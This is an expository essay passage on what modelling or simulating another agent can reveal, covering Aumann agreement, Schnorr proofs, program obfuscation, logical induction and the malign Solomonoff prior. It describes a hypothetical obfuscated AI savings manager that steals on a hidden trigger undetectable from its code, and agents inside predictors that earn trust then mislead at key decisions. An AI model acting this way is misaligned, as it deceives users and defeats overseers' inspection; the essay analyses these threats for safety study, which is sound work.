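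Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, look only at their own, and estimate the probability that the coins match. Each says 1/2, whichever way their coin landed. Their agreement is immediate and common knowledge, so further announcements would change nothing. Their two observations together show whether the coins match, which Koessler would call distributed knowledge, but neither person can learn this from the other's estimates.

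In the nine-state example, A's different observations eventually led to different numbers, but here both observations lead to the same number. The coin therefore stays private, as the High or Low card did when Alice never showed it. A modeller that has only the other person's reasoning can confirm that they will say 1/2. If it also knew how their coin landed, it would know at once whether the coins match and would not need the estimate.

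In a passage quoted by Econlib, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". With the coins, that summary leaves out everything that matters. An opinion can also leave out how much evidence the person has. In one of Aumann's examples, two people start out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each privately tosses it a few times. Someone whose only toss landed heads gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and so does someone who has seen three heads and one tail.

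A slight bias in the coins ends the perfect concealment in the matching game. If each coin lands heads 51% of the time, a person who sees heads puts the chance of a match at 51%, and one who sees tails puts it at 49%, so the first announcement reveals the speaker's coin. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a review of the 1982 paper that shares its title, makes this point with slightly unfair dice and reports that cases of complete concealment are rare in a mathematical sense. However, if the speakers round to the nearest ten per cent, both say 50% and the coins stay private.

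The review also has an example in which two people agree from the start and still learn from talking. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone tosses it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one toss, chosen at random, and neither knows which toss the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% confident that the coin favours heads. When Abigail tells Benjamin her estimate, he learns that she saw heads too, and he moves to about 94%. He can't go higher because they may have seen the same toss. If they told each other which toss they saw, they would end up at 90% if it was the same one and about 99% if it wasn't.

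*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that agreement does make both forecasters accurate when their information satisfies a condition called "rectangle substitutes". Any procedure that brings them into close agreement then also brings them close to the estimate they would reach by combining all their information. The condition roughly means that what one forecaster knows is less useful to someone who already has what the other knows. Two medical tests for the same disease are often like this. The coins are the opposite, because seeing one is useless on its own but settles the question once you have seen the other.

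### How many messages, and how much computing

The 1982 result guarantees agreement eventually, but the conversation could be very long. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson 2005) shows that approximate agreement doesn't require a long conversation, though Aaronson had expected the length to explain why honest, rational people disagree. Two agents approximately agree if their estimates differ by more than ε with probability at most δ. If they take turns announcing their estimates, they approximately agree after at most 1/(δε²) messages. To agree within 1/4 with probability 3/4, they need at most 64 messages.

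The proof tracks the average squared estimate over all possible states, weighted by the prior. When Bob hears Alice's estimate and revises his own, the average square of his new estimate exceeds that of hers by exactly the average squared difference between the two. Until they approximately agree, the average squared difference is at least δε², so each message raises the average square by at least that much. The average square cannot exceed 1, because estimates lie between 0 and 1.

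The bound on the number of messages doesn't depend on how much either agent knows. Aaronson shows that it still holds, up to a constant factor, if each agent reports only whether its estimate is high, medium or low compared with that of an imagined bystander who has heard only their conversation. Two agents with a lot of private information can therefore approximately agree while disclosing very little of it, though they may have to disclose all of it to agree exactly.

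Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice tells him that she gives them 90%. Aaronson points out, using a result of Hanson's, that Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, but she can't predict whether it will be higher or lower than hers. Such a conversation would look strange to us, because people who argue don't usually expect to be this persuasive.

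Calculating the messages is much harder than sending them. Aaronson assumes that each agent can calculate the quantity in question for any given state and can randomly sample the states that either agent would consider possible, given what that agent knows. To estimate what Bob's number means, Alice samples states that fit her own knowledge. For each of these, she samples states that Bob would then consider possible, and so on, with one layer of sampling for every message. Both agents also add a little random noise to their messages so that small sampling errors don't lead to noticeably different ones.

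With enough samples, even a referee with unlimited computing power who knew everything both agents knew could hardly tell their conversation from one between ideal Bayesians. The number of samples doesn't grow with how much the agents know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). For ε = δ = 1/2, a very loose standard of agreement, the conversation takes at most 16 messages, but Aaronson's bound on the computation is more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ samples and evaluations, a number with about 11,000 digits. This is an upper bound, and Aaronson expects better methods to lower it, particularly if the agents can sample directly from the states that fit the conversation so far. Still, it can take a lot of computation to simulate an agent whose inputs you don't have and who is also simulating you.

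### Doctors, models and calibration

Later work replaces perfect reasoning with something a real program can achieve. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor working with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever see, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each day, the model makes a prediction about a new patient, the doctor answers with another, and they continue until their predictions are within ε of each other. They then learn the patient's outcome.

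Each side only has to be calibrated given the other's last statement, and neither needs a prior. For example, on the days when the doctor said 40% and the model then answered 70%, the outcome must have occurred 70% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers, in every round of the conversation, and for the doctor's answers too. Ideal Bayesians with a correct prior meet this condition automatically, and Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for turning any predictive model into one that approximately meets it.

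If both sides meet this condition, then over a long enough run of days they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. This matches Aaronson's bound without the astronomical computation. On the days when they agree, their final predictions are also more accurate than either side's initial ones, and the gain is larger after longer conversations. If each side just names the treatment it thinks best instead of giving numbers, they need at most 1/(εδ) rounds before each considers the other's choice nearly as good as its own. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is 100 rounds instead of 1,000.

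This method doesn't solve the coin problem. If the doctor and the model each saw one of two fair coins every day and had to estimate the probability that the coins matched, both could give estimates of 50% forever. Their estimates would be perfectly calibrated and in perfect agreement, but would never reflect the answer they could get by combining what they saw.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same mathematics to model AI alignment. Any number of people and AI systems try to reach approximate agreement, with high probability, on each of a list of objectives. The paper does not assume a common prior, because we can't expect an AI to start with the same prior as every person it works with on every task. It measures how far apart the priors are for each task, and shows that the parties can find a common prior with high probability however far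 apart they start. It treats this as a best case for alignment, since the agents are trying to agree.

### Different priors

Critics most often attack the assumption of a common prior. Aumann mentions an argument by the economist John Harsanyi that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann concedes that the theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly. He doesn't consider this evidence conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

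Cowen and Hanson defend the common prior by asking what made two people's priors differ. If it was their schooling or their friends, they had the same prior before that, and the difference is one of information. If it was their genes, each should wonder why the genes they happened to get deserve more trust than the other person's. Aaronson objects that a child at Sunday school doesn't seem to be updating a prior over all possible religions, and that nothing in physics or biology predicts that people would share a prior. He suggests that having a particular prior is part of what makes someone who they are. Alice can calculate what she would believe with Bob's prior without having any reason to adopt that prior.

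*Uncommon Knowledge*, a philosophy dissertation, identifies four assumptions in Aumann's proof besides the common prior. It must be common knowledge which prior the agents share, that they update it by Bayes' rule, that they know what they know, and that they update only on truths. The dissertation shows that if any one of these assumptions is weakened, agents with the same prior can still disagree when their estimates are common knowledge.

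Forecasters can reveal their private information to each other without a common prior, and for our question that matters more than whether they agree. In the nine-state example, if B considers state 3 twice as likely as any other state, and A knows this, B's first estimate is 3/5 instead of 1/2. A can still tell that B's cell is {1,2,3,4}, and when A repeats 1/3, B can still rule out state 4. B then settles on 1/2 while A stays at 1/3. They will disagree forever, although neither has any private information left. In the coin example, by contrast, the two people agree completely but each still has private information.

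A has to know B's prior. Otherwise A may be unable to tell whether an unusual estimate comes from what B saw or from what B believed beforehand. If B is a program and A has its code, A can find the prior by running B with no observations.

### Speakers with something to gain

Aumann's agents "trust each other", so a single lie can badly mislead them. Suppose A wants B to believe that the event happened. On its second turn, A announces certainty instead of repeating 1/3. B becomes certain that the state is 4, which is false. B can't catch the lie by simulating A's honest reasoning, because an honest A would have announced certainty in state 4. To catch it, B would have to see A's observation. The lie therefore has manipulative force, like the choice of rocket in Taylor's model.

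If B knows what A wants, B expects A to announce certainty in every state, so B learns nothing from the announcement, even when it is true, and stays at 1/2. Most real cases fall between this and a fully informative exchange. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites a classic result by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that when messages are free to send, they can be more precise if the interests of sender and receiver are closer. It also cites later work by Marco Battaglini, in which a receiver who consults more than one expert on a question with several dimensions can sometimes learn everything the experts know.

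A speaker may withhold information simply to avoid disagreeing with the listener. *Disliking to disagree* (Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann, 2026) models an informed sender who has a different prior from the receiver and dislikes being seen to disagree. The sender discloses only part of what it knows, and that part tends to confirm the prior expectation of the more confident of the two.

Calibration offers some protection against a speaker who misreports their estimate. The method of Collina and colleagues keeps the model approximately calibrated whoever it is talking to. If a doctor says 90% whenever their honest estimate is 60%, the model can learn from the outcomes to treat the doctor's 90% as 60%. The exaggeration still breaks the guarantee that the two will agree, because that guarantee requires both to be calibrated. The model also needs many outcomes to learn this correction, so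 it has no such protection on a question that comes up only once or whose answer nobody learns.

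## A prover whose secret can be extracted by running it twice

In cryptography, a prover may have to convince a verifier that it has a secret key without revealing the key. Unlike Aumann's forecasters, who trust each other, the verifier trusts nothing the prover sends. Sending a password won't work, because anyone who hears it can reuse it. Cryptographers have solved this problem, and their solution includes an exact definition of when running a machine reveals the secret it holds.

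### Schnorr's protocol with small numbers

Claus Schnorr's protocol, from 1989, uses the arithmetic of remainders. For example, when the powers of 2 are divided by 23, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1, and then the list repeats. Since it repeats every eleven steps, two powers of 2 have the same remainder if their exponents differ by a multiple of 11.

The prover's secret is the exponent 7, and the public value is 2⁷ = 13. With numbers this small, anyone can find the 7 by counting along the list of powers of 2. Real systems use lists with around 2²⁵⁶ entries, and no published method lets an ordinary computer recover the exponent in a reasonable time.

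The prover picks a random value, say 3, and sends 2³ = 8, called the commitment. The verifier answers with a random challenge from 0 to 10. The prover multiplies the challenge by the secret, adds the random value, divides the sum by 11, and sends the remainder.

| Step | First run | Second run, from the saved state |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's commitment | 8 | 8 |
| Verifier's challenge | 4 | 6 |
| Prover's reply | 3 + 7 × 4 = 31, remainder 9 | 3 + 7 × 6 = 45, remainder 1 |
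| Verifier's check | 2⁹ and 8 × 13⁴ both give 6 | 2¹ and 8 × 13⁶ both give 2 |

The verifier can do this check without knowing the 3 or the 7, because 8 × 13ᶜ equals 2 to the power 3 + 7c for any challenge c.

Now suppose someone runs the prover on their own computer and saves its state just after it sends the 8. They send the challenge 4 and get the reply 9. Then they restore the saved state, send 6, and get 1. Both replies contain the same random 3, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves 9 − 1 = secret × (4 − 6). The secret is therefore (9 − 1)/(4 − 6) = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

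The random value therefore protects the secret only if the prover uses it once. A device that signs messages by Schnorr's method and accidentally repeats a random value reveals its key in the same way. A remote verifier can't restore the prover's earlier state. It can ask for a second conversation, but the prover will use a new random value.

### Knowledge as what an extractor can get

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea of a "proof of knowledge" in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989) but didn't define it formally. In *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (1992), Bellare and Goldreich found later definitions inadequate and proposed a better one. Roughly, a machine knows a secret if an efficient procedure, called the extractor, can output the secret by running the machine.

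The extractor can start the prover from any point in a conversation and see what it sends next, as often as it likes. A verifier can't do this, because it can't take back a challenge. But the extractor has less than white-box access, since it never sees the prover's private input or coin tosses. Bellare and Goldreich withhold these because they want to define the knowledge a prover demonstrates, rather than all the knowledge it has. If the prover in the example also stored a second key that it never used, rewinding might never reveal it.

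The definition also has to deal with luck. Someone who doesn't have the secret can guess the challenge before sending a commitment. If they guess 4, they can choose a reply, say 10, and work backwards to the commitment 16, which passes the check because 16 × 13⁴ and 2¹⁰ both give 12. The trick works if the verifier sends 4 and fails if it sends anything else, so the cheat succeeds one time in eleven. Bellare and Goldreich call this probability the knowledge error, κ. If a prover convinces the verifier with a probability p greater than κ, the extractor must find the secret within an average of

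|x|ᶜ / (p − κ)

steps, where |x| is the length of the public input and c is a constant. A prover that succeeds one time in eleven may know nothing, so the definition promises nothing about it. A prover that does better must have correct replies to at least two challenges for some of its commitments, and two replies are enough to calculate the secret. The closer its success rate is to one in eleven, the longer the extractor may have to search for such a pair.

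Repeating the protocol makes a prover less likely to succeed by luck. Bellare and Goldreich prove that m repetitions in a row reduce the knowledge error to essentially κᵐ. In the small example, the error after six rounds is about one in 1.8 million.

The definition puts no limit on the prover's computing power. A prover with unlimited time may know a fact that nobody else could work out even in an enormous number of steps, and an extractor with access to the prover can still get it quickly. But the definition counts each call to the prover as a single step, no matter how much work the prover does. If the modeller runs the prover on its own hardware, as Taylor's A runs B, it has to do that work too.

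In the rocket story, if B ever gave a proof of knowledge of a harmless design, A could extract the design by saving B's state and running the proof twice from that state with different challenges. B could prevent this by refusing to give the proof.

### Why one conversation teaches nothing else

A proof usually reveals more than that a claim is true. For example, the obvious way to prove that a road network has a round trip visiting every town exactly once is to show the route. Goldwasser and colleagues define a zero-knowledge proof as one that conveys nothing except that the claim is correct.

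Cryptographers show that a conversation is zero-knowledge by showing that the listener could have produced one like it alone. In Schnorr's protocol, the listener picks a challenge and a reply at random, then works out the commitment that fits them, as the cheat did but without having to guess anything. There are eleven possible challenges and eleven possible replies, so this produces 121 possible conversations, all equally likely. Real conversations, with a random commitment and a random challenge, are the same 121 with the same probabilities. A listener could therefore calculate anything it could learn from a real conversation just as well from one it had made up using only the public value 13.

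The verifier is still convinced, because it chose the challenge after seeing the commitment. A written record doesn't show which came first, so a third person has no reason to believe the record, since the verifier could have written the whole thing.

This argument depends on the verifier picking its challenge at random. A dishonest verifier might calculate the challenge from the commitment instead. With eleven possible challenges, a listener can still imitate the conversation by guessing the challenge and starting again whenever the guess is wrong, which takes about eleven attempts. With 2¹²⁸ possible challenges, it would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is infeasible, so the standard proof for full-size versions of the protocol applies only to verifiers that follow the rules.

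A prover can reveal nothing in a conversation and still have a secret that an extractor can recover, because the extractor can rewind the prover. Bellare and Goldreich point out that if a proof of knowledge is zero-knowledge, a single successful conversation can't be enough for the extractor. If it were, a listener could make up a conversation and extract the secret from it.

Zero knowledge resembles the screening-off argument in Taylor's model, where A ignores B's message because A could have worked it out from B's fact. But A could work out the exact message, while the listener here can only produce a conversation of the same kind. The listener also shouldn't ignore a real conversation, because it changes their opinion on one question, whether the prover has the secret.

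Another protocol that Bellare and Goldreich discuss shows that a message can be informative even if the receiver already knows the correct answer. A graph is a set of dots joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if you can turn one into the other by relabelling the dots. A prover claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly picks one of them, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which graph it came from. A sufficiently powerful prover can always tell if the graphs are not isomorphic, but can only guess if they are, because the shuffled graph fits both equally well.

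Twenty right answers in a row are strong evidence that the prover can tell the graphs apart, even though the verifier knows each answer before it asks, because a guessing prover would manage this only about one time in a million. The answers would give the verifier no new information only if it already knew that the prover had this ability, which is what it is testing.

A dishonest verifier could abuse this protocol by sending a graph it got elsewhere and using the prover to identify it. So before the prover answers, the verifier has to give a proof of knowledge showing that it knows which of the two graphs it shuffled. The verifier then learns nothing new about the shuffled graph from the prover's answer.

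Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson show in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption exists, every claim with short evidence that is quick to check has a zero-knowledge proof. An agent can therefore prove a great deal about its private information without disclosing it. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that mathematicians have begun to use such proofs to hide research results. The article is about a quantum-computing breakthrough that Google kept secret to prevent misuse.

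### Programs that anyone can run but nobody can read

Schnorr's prover keeps its secret only from people who can't rewind it or look inside it. Obfuscation aims to protect a program's secrets even from someone who has all its code, by rewriting the program so that it gives the same outputs but its internal workings are unintelligible.

Ideally, anything that someone could efficiently work out from the rewritten code, they could also efficiently work out by using a sealed box that accepts inputs and returns outputs. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

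A simplified version of the argument uses a program that contains two long random strings, α and β, and a secret. If you give it α, it returns β. If you give it the code of another program, it runs that program on α and returns the secret if the result is β. It returns 0 for any other input. Someone who can run the program but not see its code would have to guess α, or write a program that returns β, without knowing either string. Someone who has the code can give the program a copy of itself. The copy returns β when it receives α, so the program returns the secret. This works however thoroughly the obfuscator scrambles the code, because a scrambled copy still returns β.

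Rewinding this program wouldn't help, because it has no memory and always gives the same answer to the same input. You need to have the code but not to understand it.

Researchers then turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. In *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, Jain, Lin and Sahai define it for pairs of programs that give the same outputs and have the same size and running time. No efficient procedure should be able to tell which of the two was obfuscated. This doesn't directly guarantee that any particular fact stays hidden. If a fact is obvious from every program with the same behaviour, it may be obvious from the obfuscated version too.

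Obfuscation can still hide a password. Suppose one program stores a long random password and compares each input with it. A second program stores only a scrambled form of the password and compares it with the scrambled form of each input. The scrambling function is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, and it never gives two inputs the same result. The two programs accept exactly the same input, so nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart. If a method could extract the password from the first program after obfuscation, it would also work on the second. Anyone who had the scrambled password could then build and obfuscate the second program, apply the method, and reverse the function, which is infeasible. The first program therefore hides its password after obfuscation, even though its original code contained it in plain text.

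For years, nobody knew whether such an obfuscator existed, because every proposal relied on guesswork or new, untested assumptions. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020; conference version 2021), Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build one from four assumptions that cryptographers already took seriously, all about the difficulty of mathematical problems. The cryptographer Yuval Ishai told Quanta Magazine (2020) that there would no longer be any doubt that indistinguishability obfuscation exists.

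Program obfuscation is not yet practical. In *Obfuscation* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes the running time of the best-founded methods as "literally galactic". A newer method called diamond iO is far faster, but *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) reports that it is still infeasible to run and depends on much less tested assumptions. A third approach adds junk operations to a program and repeatedly swaps small pieces for equivalent ones. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) calls this a "wild and risky bet" because no proof links its security to a known hard problem.

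Quantum computers are another difficulty, because obfuscators built from well-founded assumptions are not secure against them (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025). Proposals that might be secure have relied on new assumptions about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers have broken many of these assumptions, according to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), who reduce the problem by showing that, given one standard lattice assumption, it would be enough to obfuscate pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. It is still unknown whether any obfuscator can withstand a quantum computer.

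### A modeller that holds all the code

These results weaken Taylor's suggestion that an agent that simulates another should in principle be able to learn every logical fact the other knows. A modeller may have an agent's complete code, run it on any input and rewind it at will, and still be unable to learn a fact that the code determines.

Bobble, the company that offered Alice an AI to manage her savings, could exploit this. Suppose it gives her the AI's full code, and the AI steals only if it receives a certain random 128-bit string. Alice could test a billion billion inputs and almost certainly miss the string. If the code were ordinary, she might notice that it treats some input differently, even if it stored the string only in scrambled form, but obfuscation can hide that too.

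Suppose Alice had a test that could tell the obfuscated thief from an obfuscated honest AI. Someone with the original code of both could use her test to find the string. They would write a program that behaves like the thief on the first half of all possible inputs and like the honest AI on the rest. This program behaves exactly like the thief if the string is in the first half, and exactly like the honest AI otherwise, so running Alice's test on an obfuscated version would reveal which half contains the string. Halving the range this way 128 times would reveal the whole string. But the original code contains the string only in a form that nobody can feasibly reverse, so Alice can't have such a test.

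She can also defend herself by running each real input in a sandbox before she lets the AI act on it. Obfuscation doesn't change what a program does, so she will see the theft before it happens. With the code, she can predict what the AI will do on any input she has, but she can't work out which input would make it steal.

Taylor gave a more extreme example in 2025, in *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer run a program on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result without decrypting anything. Taylor imagines a conscious digital mind running this way, and argues that it would probably still be conscious if someone moved the decryption key a light year away or destroyed it. If the encryption were secure, an observer who knew the computer's complete physical state couldn't efficiently work out what the mind knew, such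 as the solution to a very hard problem.

This mind also couldn't manipulate the observer through its outputs, because they look like noise without the key. An obfuscated agent is more dangerous because its messages are in plain text.

Taylor notes, however, that someone who had recorded the whole history of the universe might find the moment when the key was created. Likewise, if an agent encrypts its thoughts halfway through a simulation, the modeller's log contains both the key and the earlier thoughts. The agent is much better protected if someone else encrypted it first and the modeller received only the encrypted version.

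The protection also lasts only as long as the secret is too hard to compute from the public value. The secret 7 follows logically from the public value 13, so a logically omniscient listener would know it without a conversation. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to replace older encryption faster, after AI companies privately disclosed discoveries that affect some systems in use. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and told people to assume the problem concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Schnorr's protocol usually runs on elliptic curves today.

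The details are secret. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thinks the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed, but Hurst argues that the public wording doesn't settle the question. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, writes that the authorities see no immediate and widespread threat. Anyone who did find a fast way to recover the exponents could use the public value alone, without running a prover. A modeller that can't read an agent today can also keep a copy until it can. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

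Anthropic published separate AI-discovered results on lattices in November 2026, including a quantum attack on the structured lattices behind several new encryption standards. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack currently needs far more computation against those standards than older attacks do. The group considers other findings from the same work evidence that mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices are secure.

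These results all concern programs built to keep or prove a secret. Barak's program reveals its secret because it contains an unusual rule that makes it output the secret when given its own code. Few ordinary programs have such a rule, and the theorem leaves open whether obfuscators could perfectly protect large classes of ordinary programs. Jain and colleagues show that a special transformation can make programs hard to read, but not that programs are hard to read without it.

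Strong hiding seems unlikely to arise by accident, given how hard it is to achieve on purpose. Companies have scrambled their software for decades to stop users from modifying it, and people regularly break these schemes. But those people usually know what they are looking for, such as a key or a licence check. Someone examining an agent that wasn't designed to hide anything may not know which facts it has, or how its internal numbers represent them. This can make the agent hard to understand even without encryption, but better tools could reduce the difficulty without a breakthrough in mathematics.

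Two replies from Schnorr's prover reveal its secret because the protocol forces both to depend on the same two unknown numbers. A modeller can also rewind an ordinary agent and ask it a different question. This may expose a contradiction, but nothing guarantees that the two answers together will reveal what the agent knows. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment how much a language model with a secret gives away under such questioning.

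## Agents inside prediction algorithms

Some prediction algorithms run many other programs and combine their outputs into one forecast. If one of those programs is an agent, the algorithm simulates every step of the agent's reasoning. The agent's knowledge can still stay private, even without encryption, if the algorithm can use only the agent's output.

Researchers have proved results about how well two algorithms of this kind predict. A logical inductor predicts which mathematical statements are true by running a market in which programs place bets. The universal prior predicts any sequence of data by combining the forecasts of every possible program. Neither is practical, but the proofs show which problems good prediction protects against and which it doesn't.

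### A market in mathematical statements

An ideal Bayesian can't be unsure about mathematics. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, any true statement implies any other true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. Probability theory requires a conclusion to be at least as likely as its premise, so the Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor, 2016) proposes a standard for how reasoners should assign probabilities to mathematical claims they haven't yet checked.

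In their model, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for each statement every day. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow theorem prover releases more proofs each day. Traders are programs that use all the prices so far to choose what to buy and sell. They must be efficient, meaning that their running time on day n can't grow faster than some fixed power of n.

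A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited and its possible losses are limited. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof comes out on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. After that, it gains another 50 cents every day. Prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit them.

Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two statements is true, but neither has a proof of its own. A trader who buys ten shares of the first at 20 cents and ten of the second at 30 cents spends $5 on shares that are together worth at least $10. A logical inductor can't keep setting prices that allow this profit, so its prices have to become consistent with each other.

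Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the standard. It adds one trader a day to the market from a list of all efficient traders, and runs each with every whole-dollar budget. It scales down any order that could take a trader's losses beyond its budget. It then adds up the orders, weighting those of trader k with a budget of b dollars by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, and finally finds prices at which the combined orders can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because traders must respond smoothly to prices, so between a price at which the combined traders buy a share and one at which they sell it, there is a price at which they do neither.

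### A trader with one dollar

One of the paper's examples is a program that always prints 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The program takes longer to run as its input grows. Each day there is a new statement, "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n", which the prover can confirm only by running the program to the end. Suppose the market starts by pricing each statement at 50 cents.

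The tenth trader on the list has a budget of one dollar and bets on the pattern. It spends nearly all its money on the newest statement, has about two dollars once the statement is proved, and then bets again in the same way. At first it hardly affects the price, because the algorithm counts its orders at 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048, of their face value. But its money roughly doubles with each success, so after eleven successes its orders can count for about a dollar.

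The tenth trader can find the price at 50 cents at most twelve times, because its gains are limited. The combined orders never gain more than a dollar in total, since the daily limits of 1/2ⁿ add up to less than that. After weighting, the other traders can lose at most $2 between them, so the tenth trader's weighted gain stays below $3 and its actual gain stays below 3 × 2,048 = $6,144. Twelve doublings would give it about $4,096, and a thirteenth would take it over the limit.

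A similar argument works for any price below a dollar, although it may allow more purchases. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth statement on day n approaches a dollar, however late the proofs arrive. They compare the algorithm that produces the statements to the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no proofs, and the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who demanded rigorous ones. After checking enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could trust the next one before he had a proof.

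At first the inductor can learn of the pattern only from the trader's trades. Taylor's *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* describes these trades as messages. A trader that sends a false message by pushing a price the wrong way risks its own money. But the no-exploitation standard limits only what traders can gain. A trader could earn a fortune from good predictions and then spend it all on making one price wrong on a day when someone is relying on it. The list contains every efficient trading program, including any that reason about who will read the prices. If other traders predict more accurately and have enough money, they can bet against a program that distorts a price.

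The standard also doesn't set a date by which prices become reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take any provable statement and any level below a dollar and compute a day after which the statement's price stays above that level. Such an algorithm could be used to decide which statements have proofs, which no algorithm can do.

If the inductor learned from every fact computed along the way, like the algorithm Taylor hoped for, anything a trader worked out before placing an order would become available to everyone, as if the theorem prover had released it. The price could change before the tenth trader got rich. This would work well if the trader had explicitly derived a statement such as "the last step divides by 3 and keeps the remainder". But a trader could also follow a rule that happens to buy the right shares without containing any statement about what the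 program prints. Recording that trader's steps would give the inductor a list of operations but not the pattern, just as a log of the strings B tested didn't reveal B's method for finding rockets.

### Weighing every program by its length

Ray Solomonoff introduced the universal prior in the 1960s. It has no market, and a program's initial influence depends only on its length. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula for the weight of a string of bits x:

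M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. The probability that the next bit is 0 is the weight of the string with a 0 added, divided by the weight of the string so far.

Suppose the data so far are 0101, and only two programs print a string that begins this way. One is 10 bits long and prints a 0 next, and the other is 13 bits long and prints a 1. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the probability of a 0 is 8/9. If the next bit is a 1, the shorter program drops out for good. (In reality, infinitely many programs fit any finite string.)

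*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that the predictions become accurate after enough observations if a computable process generates the data. However, no computer can calculate the prior exactly. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that the prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length, although versions based on different languages converge as data accumulate.

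The two algorithms are closely related. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter companion to *Logical Induction*, states that a logical inductor with unlimited time to run does at least as well as the universal prior M, in the sense that the probability it gives to any finite string x is at least some fixed fraction of M(x).

### A civilisation that predicts well and waits

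The universal prior ignores how long a program takes to run. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that this could let agents inside the prior control important predictions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains the argument with the example of predicting what a person will type next. One program might simulate the person and their surroundings. Another might simulate the whole universe from the beginning and pick out the person's typing. The second program would take far more computation, but it may be shorter, because the universe probably began in a simpler state than the person's surroundings are in now. A third might simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

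Even a roundabout program like this can be short. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which you have to type every character of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost any long program is to type the command `exec` this way and then write the rest normally, because `exec` runs a piece of text as ordinary Python. A simple universe with intelligent inhabitants might provide a similar shortcut.

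To estimate how small such a universe could be, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The rules fit into 6 bytes in a favourable programming language. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take 8 bytes, though this figure is a guess, and instructions for reading one cell at regular intervals might take another 2. The total is 16 bytes, and Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable. By comparison, Xu thinks someone using the universal prior for an important decision would already have given it at least a million bytes of observations.

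The inhabitants could work out that their universe is a short program whose output affects predictions elsewhere. If they want to influence our universe, they can simulate it, predict what the person will type, and write the correct answers into the cell that the program reads. They do this for years so that the prediction algorithm never discards the program, then write something false when an important decision comes up.

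Xu argues that a program can predict well and then turn malign without extra code for the change. The program contains only the rules, the starting pattern and the instructions for reading the cell, and the inhabitants plan the change themselves.

They can also gain weight by concentrating on predicting well where someone uses the universal prior and something important depends on it. Xu estimates that they might care about only one universe in a million to a billion, and one decision in a thousand. Concentrating on these cases would multiply their weight there by between a billion and a trillion, the same advantage as making the program 30 to 40 bits shorter.

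The civilisation's plan is a logical fact because it follows from the program. The universal prior has unlimited computing power, so it could derive the plan. But its formula uses only what each program prints, not why the program prints it. In Taylor's rocket story, A could ignore B's message because A used B's fact directly. The universal prior has everything it would need to use the plan in the same way, but its formula includes no rule for doing so.

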